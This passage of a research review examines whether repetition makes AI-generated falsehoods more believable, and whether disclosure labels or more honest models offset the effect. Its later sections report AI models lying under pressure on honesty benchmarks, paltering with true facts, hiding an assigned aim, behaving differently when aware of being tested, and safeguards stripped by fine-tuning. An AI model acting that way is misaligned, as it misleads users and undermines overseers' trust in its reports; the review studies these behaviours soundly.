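The most direct evidence that repetition makes AI-generated content seem more credible comes from a study of images by Grinfeld, De keersmaecker and colleagues (2026). Participants viewed genuine and AI-generated images and later judged the credibility of those images mixed with new ones. They judged repeated images as more credible than new ones, whether the images were genuine or AI-generated, and the effect was consistent across image categories. The study was a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed its plan before the researchers knew the results, which reduces the risk of publication bias.

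In the study described in Tel Aviv University's *TAU study highlights risks of using AI in visual media*, participants judged an image's credibility by whether they thought it showed a real object or event. Repetition can therefore make people more inclined to believe that an AI-generated picture shows something that happened. It also raised the credibility of genuine images, so it would not make viewers better at telling real images from AI-generated ones.

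Repetition had a larger effect on participants who generally doubted the images. Grinfeld suggests that cautious people rely more on repetition as a sign of truth. These participants may also have had more room to raise their ratings.

A picture that seems genuine can in turn make a false claim more believable. *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images* (2025) describes a preregistered experiment in which people believed false headlines more when the accompanying AI image looked realistic and seemed to provide strong evidence. Repetition might therefore help a false story in two ways, by making its headline familiar and by making its picture look like a real photograph. The image experiments tested these two steps separately, so the size of any combined effect is unknown.

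Outside the laboratory, people who have seen a deepfake before also believe it more. In *Social Media News Use Amplifies the Illusory Truth Effects of Viral Deepfakes*, Ahmed, Bee and colleagues (2024) surveyed people in eight countries about deepfakes of Kim Kardashian, Mark Zuckerberg, Vladimir Putin and Tom Cruise that had already spread online. Participants who remembered seeing a video were more likely to find its claim accurate. The survey had 8,070 participants, according to Times Higher Education's *Repeated exposure to deepfakes makes you more likely to believe it*, and those in Singapore were the least likely to be deceived, according to NTU Singapore (2025).

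The survey covered real deepfakes that people had seen in their own feeds, but the researchers could not control who saw them. Participants who got their news from social media were more likely to believe the deepfakes, and probably also more likely to have seen them. Someone who finds a video convincing may be more likely to remember it. The survey results are consistent with the image experiment, but only the experiment shows that repetition caused the change.

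### Can simulated people fill the gaps?

None of these researchers tested what happens when a chatbot or search summary repeats the same error to someone over several weeks. Such an experiment is slow and would expose people to falsehoods, so language models are an appealing substitute for human participants. Researchers already build simulated social networks in which each user is a language model. These simulations are useful for studying repetition only if the models respond to it as people do.

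Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, instructed four models to act as social media users and showed each one five feeds of four posts, with one statement appearing in every feed. Each model then rated that statement and three new ones from 1 to 7 for truth, importance, interest or sentiment, with a separate run for each quality. The researchers repeated this with 100 statements and many different feeds, and collected about 336,000 ratings. The table shows how much higher or lower the models rated repeated statements than new ones.

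| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b-it (Google) | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (Alibaba) | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (Meta) | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano (OpenAI) | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Repetition affected the four models differently. It raised Gemma's truth ratings more than its other ratings, which is the closest match to the illusory truth effect. It raised all of Qwen's ratings, and importance most of all, so familiarity seems to have made Qwen rate statements more favorably in general. Llama's truth ratings rose slightly while its other ratings fell. GPT-5-nano's truth ratings did not change significantly, and it rated repeated statements as less interesting.

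A researcher simulating a disinformation campaign could therefore find a large effect of repetition or none, depending on the model. Bouleimen and colleagues suggest Gemma as the most realistic choice for such simulations, but the recommendation is fairly weak because they did not have people rate the same statements. Gemma's sentiment ratings of repeated statements also rose by 0.70 points, whereas in people repetition affects judgments of truth much more than liking, at least when liking is measured by how pretty a sentence is, as Vogel and colleagues did.

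The number of ratings also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the models gave practically identical answers when the researchers ran the same feed three times. The other posts in the feed accounted for about a quarter of the variation in ratings, as much as the statements themselves. Repetition, the type of rating and the choice of model together explained only 6%. All four models were small, and larger ones might behave differently.

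Simulated users also lack the kind of forgetting that matters most for repeated falsehoods. When the models rated the statements, all five copies of the repeated statement were still in their input. A person who saw a claim last month may have forgotten its source and label and lost most of the feeling of familiarity, each at a different speed. To learn how these losses combine, researchers still need to retest people weeks later.

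## Do AI disclosure labels offset the effect?

AI disclosure labels probably offset only a small part of the effect of repetition, though nobody seems to have tested this directly. These labels tell readers only that AI made or altered some content. In experiments where people saw each item once, the labels usually lowered belief in headlines, news articles and images a little. They did not make AI-written arguments less persuasive, and in one experiment they made people more willing to believe unlabeled false claims.

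### Process labels and harm labels

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, distinguish labels by purpose. A process label, such as "AI-generated", describes how the content was made. A harm label, such as "false" or "misleading", warns that the content may deceive. A platform can add a process label without judging the claim, but somebody has to check the claim before adding a harm label.

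In late 2023 the researchers showed 7,579 Americans one social media post each. Every post contained an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. Some people saw their post without a label, and others saw it with one of several labels. After a short unrelated task, everyone rated how much they believed the post's claim. The table shows how much each label lowered belief compared with no label, in standard deviations.

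| Label | First experiment (3,223 people) | Second experiment (4,356 people) |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | 0.14 | about 0.23 |
| Manipulated | 0.27 | – |
| False | 0.23 | – |
| Altered | – | about 0.17 |
| Misleading | – | about 0.21 |
| Misleading and AI-generated | – | 0.34 |
| Misleading and altered | – | 0.28 |

The figures marked "about" follow from the averages that Wittenberg and colleagues report for each part of a label. A process label alone lowered belief, even though it did not mention truth. Adding a harm label lowered belief further, but the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the two separate effects.

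The "AI-generated" label had almost no effect on what people said they would do with the post. In the first experiment, it lowered their willingness to share by 0.04 standard deviations (95% interval from a fall of 0.15 to a rise of 0.08), while the other labels lowered it noticeably. Sharing matters here because each share can repeat the claim to someone who has already seen it.

Dutch participants responded less to labels. Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues (2025), in *No easy fix to countering AI-generated visual disinformation*, showed 1,018 adults a false post about climate change or immigration with an AI-generated picture. The post had either no notice or one from an AI system, independent fact-checkers or other users (a "community note"). All three notices also said the claim was misleading, so even the AI notice combined a process label with a harm label.

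People rated their agreement with the false claim from 1 to 7. The average was 3.07 without a notice, 2.84 with the AI notice, 2.76 with the fact-checkers' notice and 2.69 with the community note, but these differences were not statistically significant. The AI notice lowered agreement by about 0.12 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.17 given roughly 250 people in each group. This is compatible with the 0.14 that Wittenberg and colleagues found for a plain AI label, but probably not with the 0.34 they found for a combined label.

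Community notes did lower agreement with immigration claims, from 3.31 to 2.56. They reduced the picture's credibility most among people with strong anti-immigration views, who were also the most inclined to find it credible. But this is one result among many comparisons, and the notes did not have the same effect on climate claims.

### Labels on arguments and chatbots

Labeling AI-written policy arguments did not make them less persuasive in an experiment that Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) reported in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans each read one of four messages written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, such as a case for letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about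 the author.

Gallegos and colleagues found that the messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The gain with an AI label differed from the gain without one by only 0.11 points (95% interval −1.73 to 1.96). People also judged the message about equally accurate, and were about equally willing to share it, with or without the label. Of those who saw a label, 92% believed it, so the label's failure wasn't due to people ignoring it.

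The label's wording may have made the messages more persuasive, because "expert AI model" sounds like a recommendation. The researchers also corrected factual errors in the messages and chose policies on which few people had firm views. Readers could judge the arguments on their merits, which is harder with a bare claim that a medicine has a side effect.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested labels in live conversations. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults chatted with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw no label. A second saw an "AI-generated" label, in the European Union's official design, on a card before the chat and in a banner throughout. The third saw the same label plus the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to hide its aim.

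Support rose by 12.6 points without a label, 13.1 with a plain label and 6.3 when people could read the instructions. The plain label probably made no difference because participants learned nothing new from it. In every group, 98% or 99% of participants knew they had talked to an AI, and 29.5% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that their results don't apply to feeds, where readers may not know who or what produced a post.

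Disclosing intent is also of little use against ordinary AI errors, such as a search summary that gives the wrong year for an event, because there is no hidden aim to reveal. Disclosure would be useful in a propaganda campaign, but the operators have good reason to leave it out.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar gap between what people thought of an AI system that flattered them and how much it influenced them. A basic AI disclosure did not change any measured opinion of the system. A warning that the system was sycophantic lowered trust in it by up to 0.18 standard deviations, but had limited effect on how much people followed its advice.

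### True claims lose credibility too

In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed a random sample of 3,861 British adults a news article about universal basic income. For half of them, the article ended with the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence". The label lowered the article's accuracy rating by 0.16 points on a five-point scale but did not change support for the policy.

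The penalty was smaller among people who had first read a short text explaining generative AI and its use in journalism. Based on the published averages, the label lowered accuracy ratings by about 0.08 points in this group and about 0.24 points among the others. Wang and colleagues suggest that the explanation made AI writing seem more normal. If so, labels may have less effect as people get used to AI content than they did in these experiments, most of which date from 2023 to 2025.

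*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) found that labels on AI-generated headlines lowered accuracy ratings by 0.12 points on a six-point scale. True headlines also lost credibility, because people assumed that AI had produced the whole story on its own. Labels that lower belief in true and false claims alike do not help people tell them apart.

In a Chinese experiment, an AI disclosure label made people worse at telling accurate posts from false ones. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, asked 433 people to rate eight posts about food safety and disease, in the style of the social network Weibo. GPT-4 wrote all eight, basing four on accurate information and four on known rumours. Each post appeared at random with or without a red notice that it "was detected as being generated by AI".

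The AI disclosure label lowered the credibility of accurate posts by 0.21 points on a five-point scale and raised the credibility of false posts. The published coefficients seem to imply that false posts gained about 0.7 points, which would be far larger than any other label effect described here. Lin and Zhang suggest that readers associate machines with objectivity, which helps false posts that sound factual, and that attitudes to AI are more favourable in China. In line with this, the label lowered the credibility of accurate posts more among people with more negative attitudes to AI.

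A simpler explanation is that the notice made people less sure of their judgments. Lin and Zhang chose accurate posts that an earlier group had rated above 3.5 and false posts that it had rated between 1.5 and 2.5. Anything that pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale would therefore lower the ratings of accurate posts and raise those of false ones. The study used only eight posts on two topics, so the result needs repeating before anyone concludes that AI labels generally make falsehoods more believable.

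### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Content | Wording of the label | Outcome | Change with the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wittenberg and colleagues | Misleading AI images | "AI-generated" | Belief in the claim | Down 0.14 to 0.23 standard deviations |
| Weikmann and colleagues | False posts with AI images | "Made with AI", plus "misleading" | Agreement with the claim | Down 0.23 of 7 points, not significant |
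| Altay and Gilardi | News headlines | AI-generated | Accuracy | Down 0.12 of 6 points |
| Wang and colleagues | News article | "generated by ChatGPT" | Accuracy | Down 0.16 of 5 points |
| Wang and colleagues | News article | "generated by ChatGPT" | Support for the policy | No detectable change |
| Gallegos and colleagues | Policy arguments | "expert AI model" | Support for the policy | No detectable change |
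| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Chatbot conversations | "AI-generated" | Support for the policy | No detectable change |
| Lin and Zhang | Science posts | "detected as being generated by AI" | Credibility | Down for true posts, up for false ones |

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from what they measured. Labels usually lowered accuracy ratings but left opinions about policies unchanged. People may doubt an article a little more and still find its argument convincing. The experiments on accuracy are more relevant here because researchers measure the effect of repetition with truth ratings.

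Content and wording may explain some of the rest. Viewers learn from a label on a realistic picture that the apparent evidence may not be real, whereas chatbot users already know what a label would tell them. An "expert" AI also sounds more reliable than one "detected" by a filter. None of these experiments varied content, wording and outcome together, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

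### Content without a label

Once some posts have AI labels, readers may take a missing label as a sign that a post is genuine. Wittenberg and colleagues call this implied authenticity. Other researchers have described a similar "implied truth effect" for fact-check tags, in which people trust untagged stories more because they assume someone has checked them.

The main evidence on AI labels comes from Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*. In April 2025 they showed 24 posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union and asked whether they believed the claim in each. Half of the posts had AI-generated images and half had human-made ones, with six true and six false claims in each half. One group saw no labels, another saw correct labels on all the AI images, and the last saw labels of which one in three was wrong or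 missing.

The table compares the two groups that saw labels with the group that saw none. The changes are rough figures calculated from the published statistical model's coefficients.

| Claim | Image | Change in the share of people who believed it |
|---|---|---|
| False | AI-generated | Down about 3 percentage points |
| False | Human-made | Up about 3 points |
| True | AI-generated | Down about 5 points |
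| True | Human-made | No detectable change |

The labels reduced belief in false claims with AI images by about as much as they increased belief in false claims with human-made images. Someone who sees equal numbers of both kinds of image would believe about as many false claims as without labels, and fewer true ones. Discernment was slightly lower with labels. Höltervennhoff and colleagues conclude that people used the labels as a shortcut for judging truth instead of examining the claims.

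AI labels never apply to old photographs with false captions, a common form of misinformation. People also believed more of the false claims with AI images when some of those images lacked labels than when all of them were labelled. Labels are often easy to avoid, because platforms rely heavily on uploaders to declare AI content or on file metadata that a screenshot discards.

This side effect may not extend to text. Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that Altay and Gilardi found no such gain for unlabelled headlines, and suggest that visual and textual misinformation may affect people differently. Participants in the Höltervennhoff study had also just read that the platform used a system to label AI images, which may have drawn more attention to missing labels than an ordinary feed would.

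### Labels, repetition and time

No published experiment seems to have shown people claims with and without AI labels, repeated some of them, and measured belief weeks later. For now, any prediction of the result has to rely on separate experiments on labels and on repetition, and on what psychologists know about other source cues.

A visible label might roughly cancel the effect of a modest amount of repetition. Altay and Gilardi's label lowered the rated accuracy of headlines by 0.12 points on a six-point scale. In Pillai and Fazio's experiments, three exposures to headlines raised truth ratings by 0.13 to 0.20 points, also on a six-point scale. If the two effects add, as the effects of trusted sources and repetition did in experiments by Nadarevic and colleagues, a repeated headline with a label would be about as believable as a new one without it, or slightly more so. The comparison is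 loose because the headlines and participants differed between the studies.

A label shown only at the first encounter would probably do less. When Bell and colleagues labelled some product claims as advertising and others as scientific studies, the labels had no significant effect on the later truth ratings of people who had only read the claims. "Advertising" is arguably a stronger reason for doubt than "AI-generated", because readers know advertisers want to sell something.

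People also seem to forget whether AI or a person wrote something. In *Who—or What—Told You?*, Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026) found that 101 online participants remembered this poorly. The study was small and preliminary, but people often forget other kinds of sources too. If a label lowered ratings by 0.12 points but only half of readers remembered it, the average rating would fall by 0.06, less than half of the smallest gain from repetition in Pillai and Fazio's experiments.

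Even when readers remember an AI label, it gives them less reason to doubt a claim than the "false" cues in the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues, because plenty of AI-written text is accurate. Treating the label as a sign of falsehood would lead readers to disbelieve many true claims, as a general warning does.

Wittenberg and colleagues, as well as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, warn that people may also respond less to labels as they get used to them.

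### What the law requires

The main laws call for process labels. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI system. It also covers the disclosure of AI-generated content. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that lawmakers in 2026 moved the deadline for most high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 but kept the August 2026 date for the transparency rules.

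The start date for the duty to mark AI output is less clear. BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today*, a short news item, gives 2 December 2026. The most likely explanation is that the amended law gave some providers four more months to add the marks.

Article 50 has gaps that matter for repeated claims. *More Human or More AI?* (2026) notes that the rule exempts content that a person has reviewed, so an article that AI wrote and an editor skimmed can appear without a label. Some marks are also invisible to readers. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that Anthropic has set out how it will mark text from its model Claude. Such a watermark helps software identify the text, but readers learn of it only if a platform adds a visible label.

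California passed its AI Transparency Act in September 2024, and a 2025 amendment set it to take effect on 2 August 2026. According to Wittenberg and colleagues, it requires "clear, conspicuous" disclosures for AI-generated images, video and audio. That list leaves out text, where chatbots and search summaries make most of their errors. China has required service providers to mark AI-generated content, including text, since 1 September 2025.

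### How much could a label remove?

The total effect of a label depends on how much content has one, how many people notice it and how well it works on those who do. As an illustration, suppose a label reaches half of the AI-made falsehoods in circulation, half of the viewers notice it, and it removes 30% of the gain in belief from repetition among those who notice. The total gain then falls by

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 7.5%.

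If repetition would raise the average rating by 0.20 points without labels, it raises the rating by 0.185 points with current labelling, a 7.5% reduction. Labelling every falsehood would double the reduction to 15%, and it would reach 30% only if every viewer also noticed the label.

None of these three shares was measured, and the share of viewers who notice the label could vary widely. In the chatbot experiment, 97.8% of people remembered the label, but it appeared both on a card and in a permanent banner. Wittenberg and colleagues used a small banner under the image, and some participants said they missed it at first even though they saw only one post. A reader scrolling past hundreds of posts would probably miss more labels.

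The calculation also leaves out the side effect on unlabelled content. If viewers who notice labels believe the unlabelled half of the falsehoods 10% more, this adds 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 2.5% to the total, and the net reduction is 5%. If the side effect were as strong as the benefit, as it roughly was in the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, the net reduction would be zero.

Harm labels could remove more of the gain, but they would reach fewer claims because somebody has to check each one. Suppose a "false" label reached 5% of falsehoods, half of viewers noticed it, and it removed the whole gain among those who did. It would lower the total gain by 0.05 × 0.5 × 1 = 2.5%. Fact-checkers would have to label 15% of falsehoods to match the 7.5% reduction from the AI label. They could reduce the gain more with the same effort by starting with the claims people see most often.

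## Would more honest models offset the effect?

More honest models would probably offset part of the effect of repetition, because people would see fewer AI-written falsehoods. They would not eliminate the effect, since an honest model can still be wrong and people would still read false claims elsewhere. Nobody seems to have compared belief in repeated claims from more and less honest models. The evidence comes from tests of the models, a study of persuasive chatbots and older experiments on repetition.

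### What an honesty guarantee could promise

The simplest guarantee is that a model never asserts something it represents as false. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) calls a breach of this rule an "honesty bug" and defines it as an explicit claim that conflicts with the model's own judgment at the time. The rule applies only where the task calls for faithful communication, so a lying character in a short story doesn't break it. Developers can train a model to follow the rule and test it with prompts that push it toward a false answer.

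A fuller guarantee of honesty would also require a model to express doubt accurately. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence are true. Suppose a calibrated chatbot answers 100 questions, 60 with 99% confidence and 40 with 70% confidence. About 13 answers will be false, including about 12 of the 40. If the chatbot words all 40 as uncertain, it attaches doubt to nearly every false claim, but also to about 28 true ones.

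In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) instead proposed an external standard requiring AI systems to avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that AI systems of the time should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. Certification bodies would assess whether a system is reliably truthful, and adjudication bodies would rule on challenged statements.

Under this standard, evaluators have to work out only whether a model's statement is true, not what the model believes. The standard also closes a loophole that Evans and colleagues call strategic delusion. If a company's training rewards a sales chatbot for exaggerating but its tests penalise lies, the chatbot may come to represent the exaggerations as true. It would then pass the honesty tests and go on misleading customers.

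The drawback is that somebody has to decide what is true. Evans and colleagues warn that political interests could capture the process and use it for censorship or propaganda, and that mistaken official verdicts could become hard to correct. They suggest aiming the rules at egregious untruths and leaving AI systems free to propose unconventional theories. For repeated claims, certification would matter more than adjudication, because an adjudicator usually rules on a statement after people have read it.

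### Honest but wrong

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates lying from being wrong. It defines a model's belief as the answer the model gives consistently when nothing pushes it to deceive. A model lies if it makes a statement that differs from its belief in order to get someone to accept that statement, and it is inaccurate if its belief is false.

Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1986, but a Google AI Overview gave the year as 1987. The table shows four ways a chatbot could answer a reader who asks for the year.

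| Answer to neutral questions | Answer to the reader | Honest? | Accurate belief? | What the reader learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 1986 | Yes | Yes | The right year |
| 1986 | 1987 | No | Yes | The wrong year |
| 1987 | 1987 | Yes | No | The wrong year |
| 1987 | 1986 | No | No | The right year |

A guarantee against lying prevents the wrong year in the second row but not in the third. The reader sees the same sentence in both cases, so repeating it should have the same effect on belief. How much the guarantee would help therefore depends on what share of AI-made falsehoods are lies rather than honest mistakes. The audits of AI search answers don't separate the two.

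### How developers measure honesty

In the MASK test, researchers first give a model a prompt that pressures it to say something false, such as a request for a press statement that would sound better with a different poverty rate. They then ask it neutral questions about the same fact several times to find out what it normally answers. A second AI model extracts the claim from each reply, and a program compares the claims. Ren and colleagues checked 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automated result in 86.4% of them.

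One study tested 30 models on about 1,500 examples. In the ten results it lists, the share of examples in which a model lied ranged from 26.6% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for xAI's Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). A more knowledgeable model has more opportunities to lie, since a model can only contradict an answer it has.

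Honesty scores have risen a good deal since then. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, gives a MASK honesty score of 95.4%. If Anthropic calculates the score as Ren and colleagues do, its models went from lying in about a quarter of the examples to about one in twenty. But the score only matched that of the best earlier Claude models, while the share of correct answers on a set of hard factual questions rose from about 41% to 60.1%.

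Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that this later model is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often follows instructions to assert claims it represents as false when it judges that they would cause little harm. Readers are least likely to question small, harmless-looking errors, so this exception matters more for repetition than it may seem to.

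Mythos 5.1 also declines to answer factual questions less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, so it gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Anthropic reports a slightly lower net accuracy score for Mythos 5.1, but a net score doesn't show how many false claims readers see. If the score were right answers minus wrong ones, a model with 60 right, 10 wrong and 30 declined would score 50, and so would a model with 70 right, 20 wrong and 10 declined. Readers of the second model would see twice as many false claims.

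### What the tests leave out

Only lies lower a model's MASK score, so evasive replies count as honest. So do replies on subjects where the model answers neutral questions inconsistently, because it has no belief to contradict. A model that says whatever is convenient on such a subject resembles the bullshitters whose false statements students found harder to discount than a liar's.

*From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), a set of tests for government use of AI in Dutch, scores honesty by whether a model admits its limitations instead of confidently inventing an answer. A model could do well on that test and badly on MASK, or the reverse, so a claim that a model is "honest" is hard to interpret without knowing which test was used.

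Some researchers try to read a model's belief from its internal workings instead of its answers. *The Hypocrisy Gap* (2026) describes one such measure for cases where a model agrees with a user's mistake to flatter them. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the measure scored between 0.55 and 0.74. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports better results with probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, but acknowledges that it is hard to say in general whether a model believes something.

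These methods target lies, so good results don't show that they can find honest mistakes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) asked a model each question five times and discarded the questions on which its usual answer was wrong. That makes sense for testing a lie detector, but it removes every case in which the model would mislead readers without lying.

A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Claude Mythos 5.2 showed signs that awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43% of the transcripts from one audit. Anthropic did not report whether this awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that finding no failures in tests does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

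### Stopping a falsehood before anyone reads it

The best argument for more honest models is that they prevent falsehoods before anyone reads them. Warnings and accuracy checks work when they reach people before or during the first reading, and they require effort from the reader. Labels work only if people notice them and later remember them, and a falsehood can still feel familiar after its label is forgotten. If a model never writes the falsehood, readers don't have to do anything, and the model's output doesn't make the falsehood familiar.

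Training that makes a model more honest would also affect every sentence it writes, including claims that nobody would check individually. An average AI Overview contains about 13 claims, most of them incidental to what the reader wanted to know, and fact-checkers could never tag them all.

When a model has to mention a doubtful claim, it can express the doubt in the same sentence. Doubtful phrasing reduced the effect of repetition in the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues. Unlike a label, it stays with the text when somebody copies it, but it can still disappear when people retell the claim in their own words.

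A strict guarantee could also make propaganda more expensive to produce, but only if it covers text that a model writes for someone else. The operators of DC Weekly needed a model to rewrite articles, not to tell them falsehoods. A company could argue that a model used this way asserts nothing, just as a translator is not responsible for a book's claims. The MASK test is stricter. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the test's six types of pressure, which include requests to generate disinformation and to continue a draft that contains falsehoods. Another type checks whether a model sticks to a falsehood it has already produced. A model that did so would expose the same reader to the same claim twice in one conversation.

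### When a chatbot argues for a conspiracy theory

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that a model's truthfulness changes what people believe. In three experiments, 2,724 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers instructed the model to argue for the theory with some people and against it with others. Participants could send up to ten messages, so the results concern argument in a conversation, not passive exposure to a repeated claim.

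The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, and the second used the standard version. The third used the standard version with an instruction to "always use accurate and truthful arguments". The table shows how far belief in the theory moved on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column gives the average accuracy of the model's claims when it argued for the theory, as rated by another AI system with web access.

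| Version of GPT-4o | Participants | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | Accuracy of claims for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.7 | −12.1 | 70 |
| Standard | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 | 77 |
| Standard, told to be accurate | 818 | +4.8 | −11.2 | 90 |

Without an instruction to be accurate, the model persuaded people of a conspiracy theory about as well as it talked them out of one. The instruction cut its power to promote the theories by more than half but made little difference to its power to refute them. The model failed to support the theory in about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to. Sometimes it began by supporting the theory but ended up arguing against it as it set out accurate facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations.

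Belief in the theories still rose by 4.8 points on average, because the model could mislead with true statements by emphasising suggestive facts and leaving out the context, a tactic known as paltering. Neither MASK nor the probes in *Telling FIBS* would catch this, since both test for false statements. An outside standard applied to each statement separately would miss it too.

The accuracy instruction is promising evidence of what training could achieve, but not a guarantee. The researchers added it, and someone running a disinformation campaign would leave it out. OpenAI's ordinary safeguards, which were in place for the second experiment, made no significant difference. GPT-4o is also several generations old, and newer models may refuse more often or argue more skilfully.

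### Honest mistakes

An honest model can repeat a falsehood because its sources are wrong. *New sources of inaccuracy?* gives an example from February 2025, when a Google AI Overview presented as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers. If the model treated the story as true, it was not lying. Searching the web makes answers more accurate on average, but it also exposes a model to jokes, conflicting pages and deliberately planted text.

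Calibrated doubt helps only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. A fluent but unreliable page that nobody contradicts may leave the model as confident as a reliable page would. This is most likely for new or obscure subjects.

False explanations can be very persuasive, regardless of why a model gives them. In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had 1,192 people each rate 20 headlines or trivia statements. After each rating, an AI system called it true or false, with or without an explanation, and people could revise their answer. Explanations for the wrong verdict changed beliefs more than explanations for the right one, and made people more likely to believe false headlines than a wrong verdict alone did.

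Danry and colleagues describe the wrong explanations as deceptive, but participants saw only the text and could not know whether the system had lied or made a mistake. An honest mistake in the same words should have persuaded them just as well. The experiment is therefore a reason to want accurate models, but it supports making models more honest only to the extent that honesty prevents such explanations. The explanations came from GPT-3, an early model, and the researchers had filtered them for quality.

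### Fewer encounters or none

Even a perfectly truthful chatbot would not stop its users from meeting a false claim on social media, in conversation or through another company's model. The logarithmic curve that Hassan and Barber fitted to their ratings gives a rough idea of how much is left when honest models remove some of a person's encounters with a claim:

gain = b × ln(1 + n).

Suppose somebody would otherwise meet a false claim 20 times, and honest models cut this to 10. The share of the gain that disappears is

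1 − ln(11) / ln(21) = 1 − 2.40 / 3.04 = 21%.

The result doesn't depend on how strong the effect of repetition is, because b cancels out. The table shows other reductions from 20 exposures, with the gain in points on a six-point scale when b is 0.4.

| Exposures that remain | Gain | Share of the gain removed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.22 | – |
| 10 | 0.96 | 21% |
| 5 | 0.72 | 41% |
| 1 | 0.28 | 77% |
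| 0 | 0 | 100% |

Removing the last remaining exposure takes away 23% of the original gain, slightly more than removing the first ten does. Halving the exposures may reduce the gain by even less than the formula predicts, because people's ratings flattened more sharply than the curve.

The result is quite different if the 20 exposures are to 20 different claims. Each claim then adds 0.28 points, and honest models that remove half of the claims remove half of the total gain. More honest models would therefore help most with errors that appear in only one place, such as an invented side effect that only a chatbot mentions, and least with a slogan that a campaign repeats through many channels. Both calculations ignore fading of the effect between exposures.

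Campaigns also don't have to use an honest model. Costello and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o that had lost most of its safeguards through further training, and it promoted a conspiracy theory as instructed in 97% of conversations. One developer's guarantee of honesty covers only text from its own models.

### Corrections that repeat the claim

Honest models will often have to correct false claims, and a correction usually repeats the claim. Readers might forget the correction while the claim still feels familiar. Mattavelli and colleagues list several experiments, including one by Skurnik and colleagues in 2005, in which repetition raised belief even though the researchers had told people that the claims were false. Such experiments usually compare these claims with ones that people have never seen, so they are a poor guide to how a correction affects someone who has already heard a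 rumour.

The conspiracy study is better evidence for that situation. After the model argued for a theory, the researchers told participants that it might have misled them. A second AI conversation then identified and rebutted each false claim. Belief fell by 17.7 points from its level just after the first conversation and ended 5.8 points below where it started. (The figures come from separate comparisons, so they don't add up exactly.) With the standard GPT-4o, the correction lowered belief by 14.6 points, again to below the starting level.

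Repeating the claims evidently did not cancel the correction. But participants gave their final ratings immediately, while they still remembered the correction. If familiarity causes corrections to backfire, the effect should appear weeks later, and the researchers did not report a delayed test. The correction was also unusually thorough. A single sentence in a search summary might have a weaker effect and be easier to forget.

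The logarithmic curve suggests when repeating a claim is risky. One more exposure adds

b × ln((2 + n) / (1 + n))

to belief, where n is the number of earlier exposures. With b at 0.4, mentioning a false claim adds 0.28 points for someone who has never met it, but only 0.03 for someone who has met it ten times. The correction then has to outweigh that gain. A chatbot can therefore correct a rumour that a user brings up at very little cost, whereas debunking a rumour the user has never heard of has a larger cost and less benefit.

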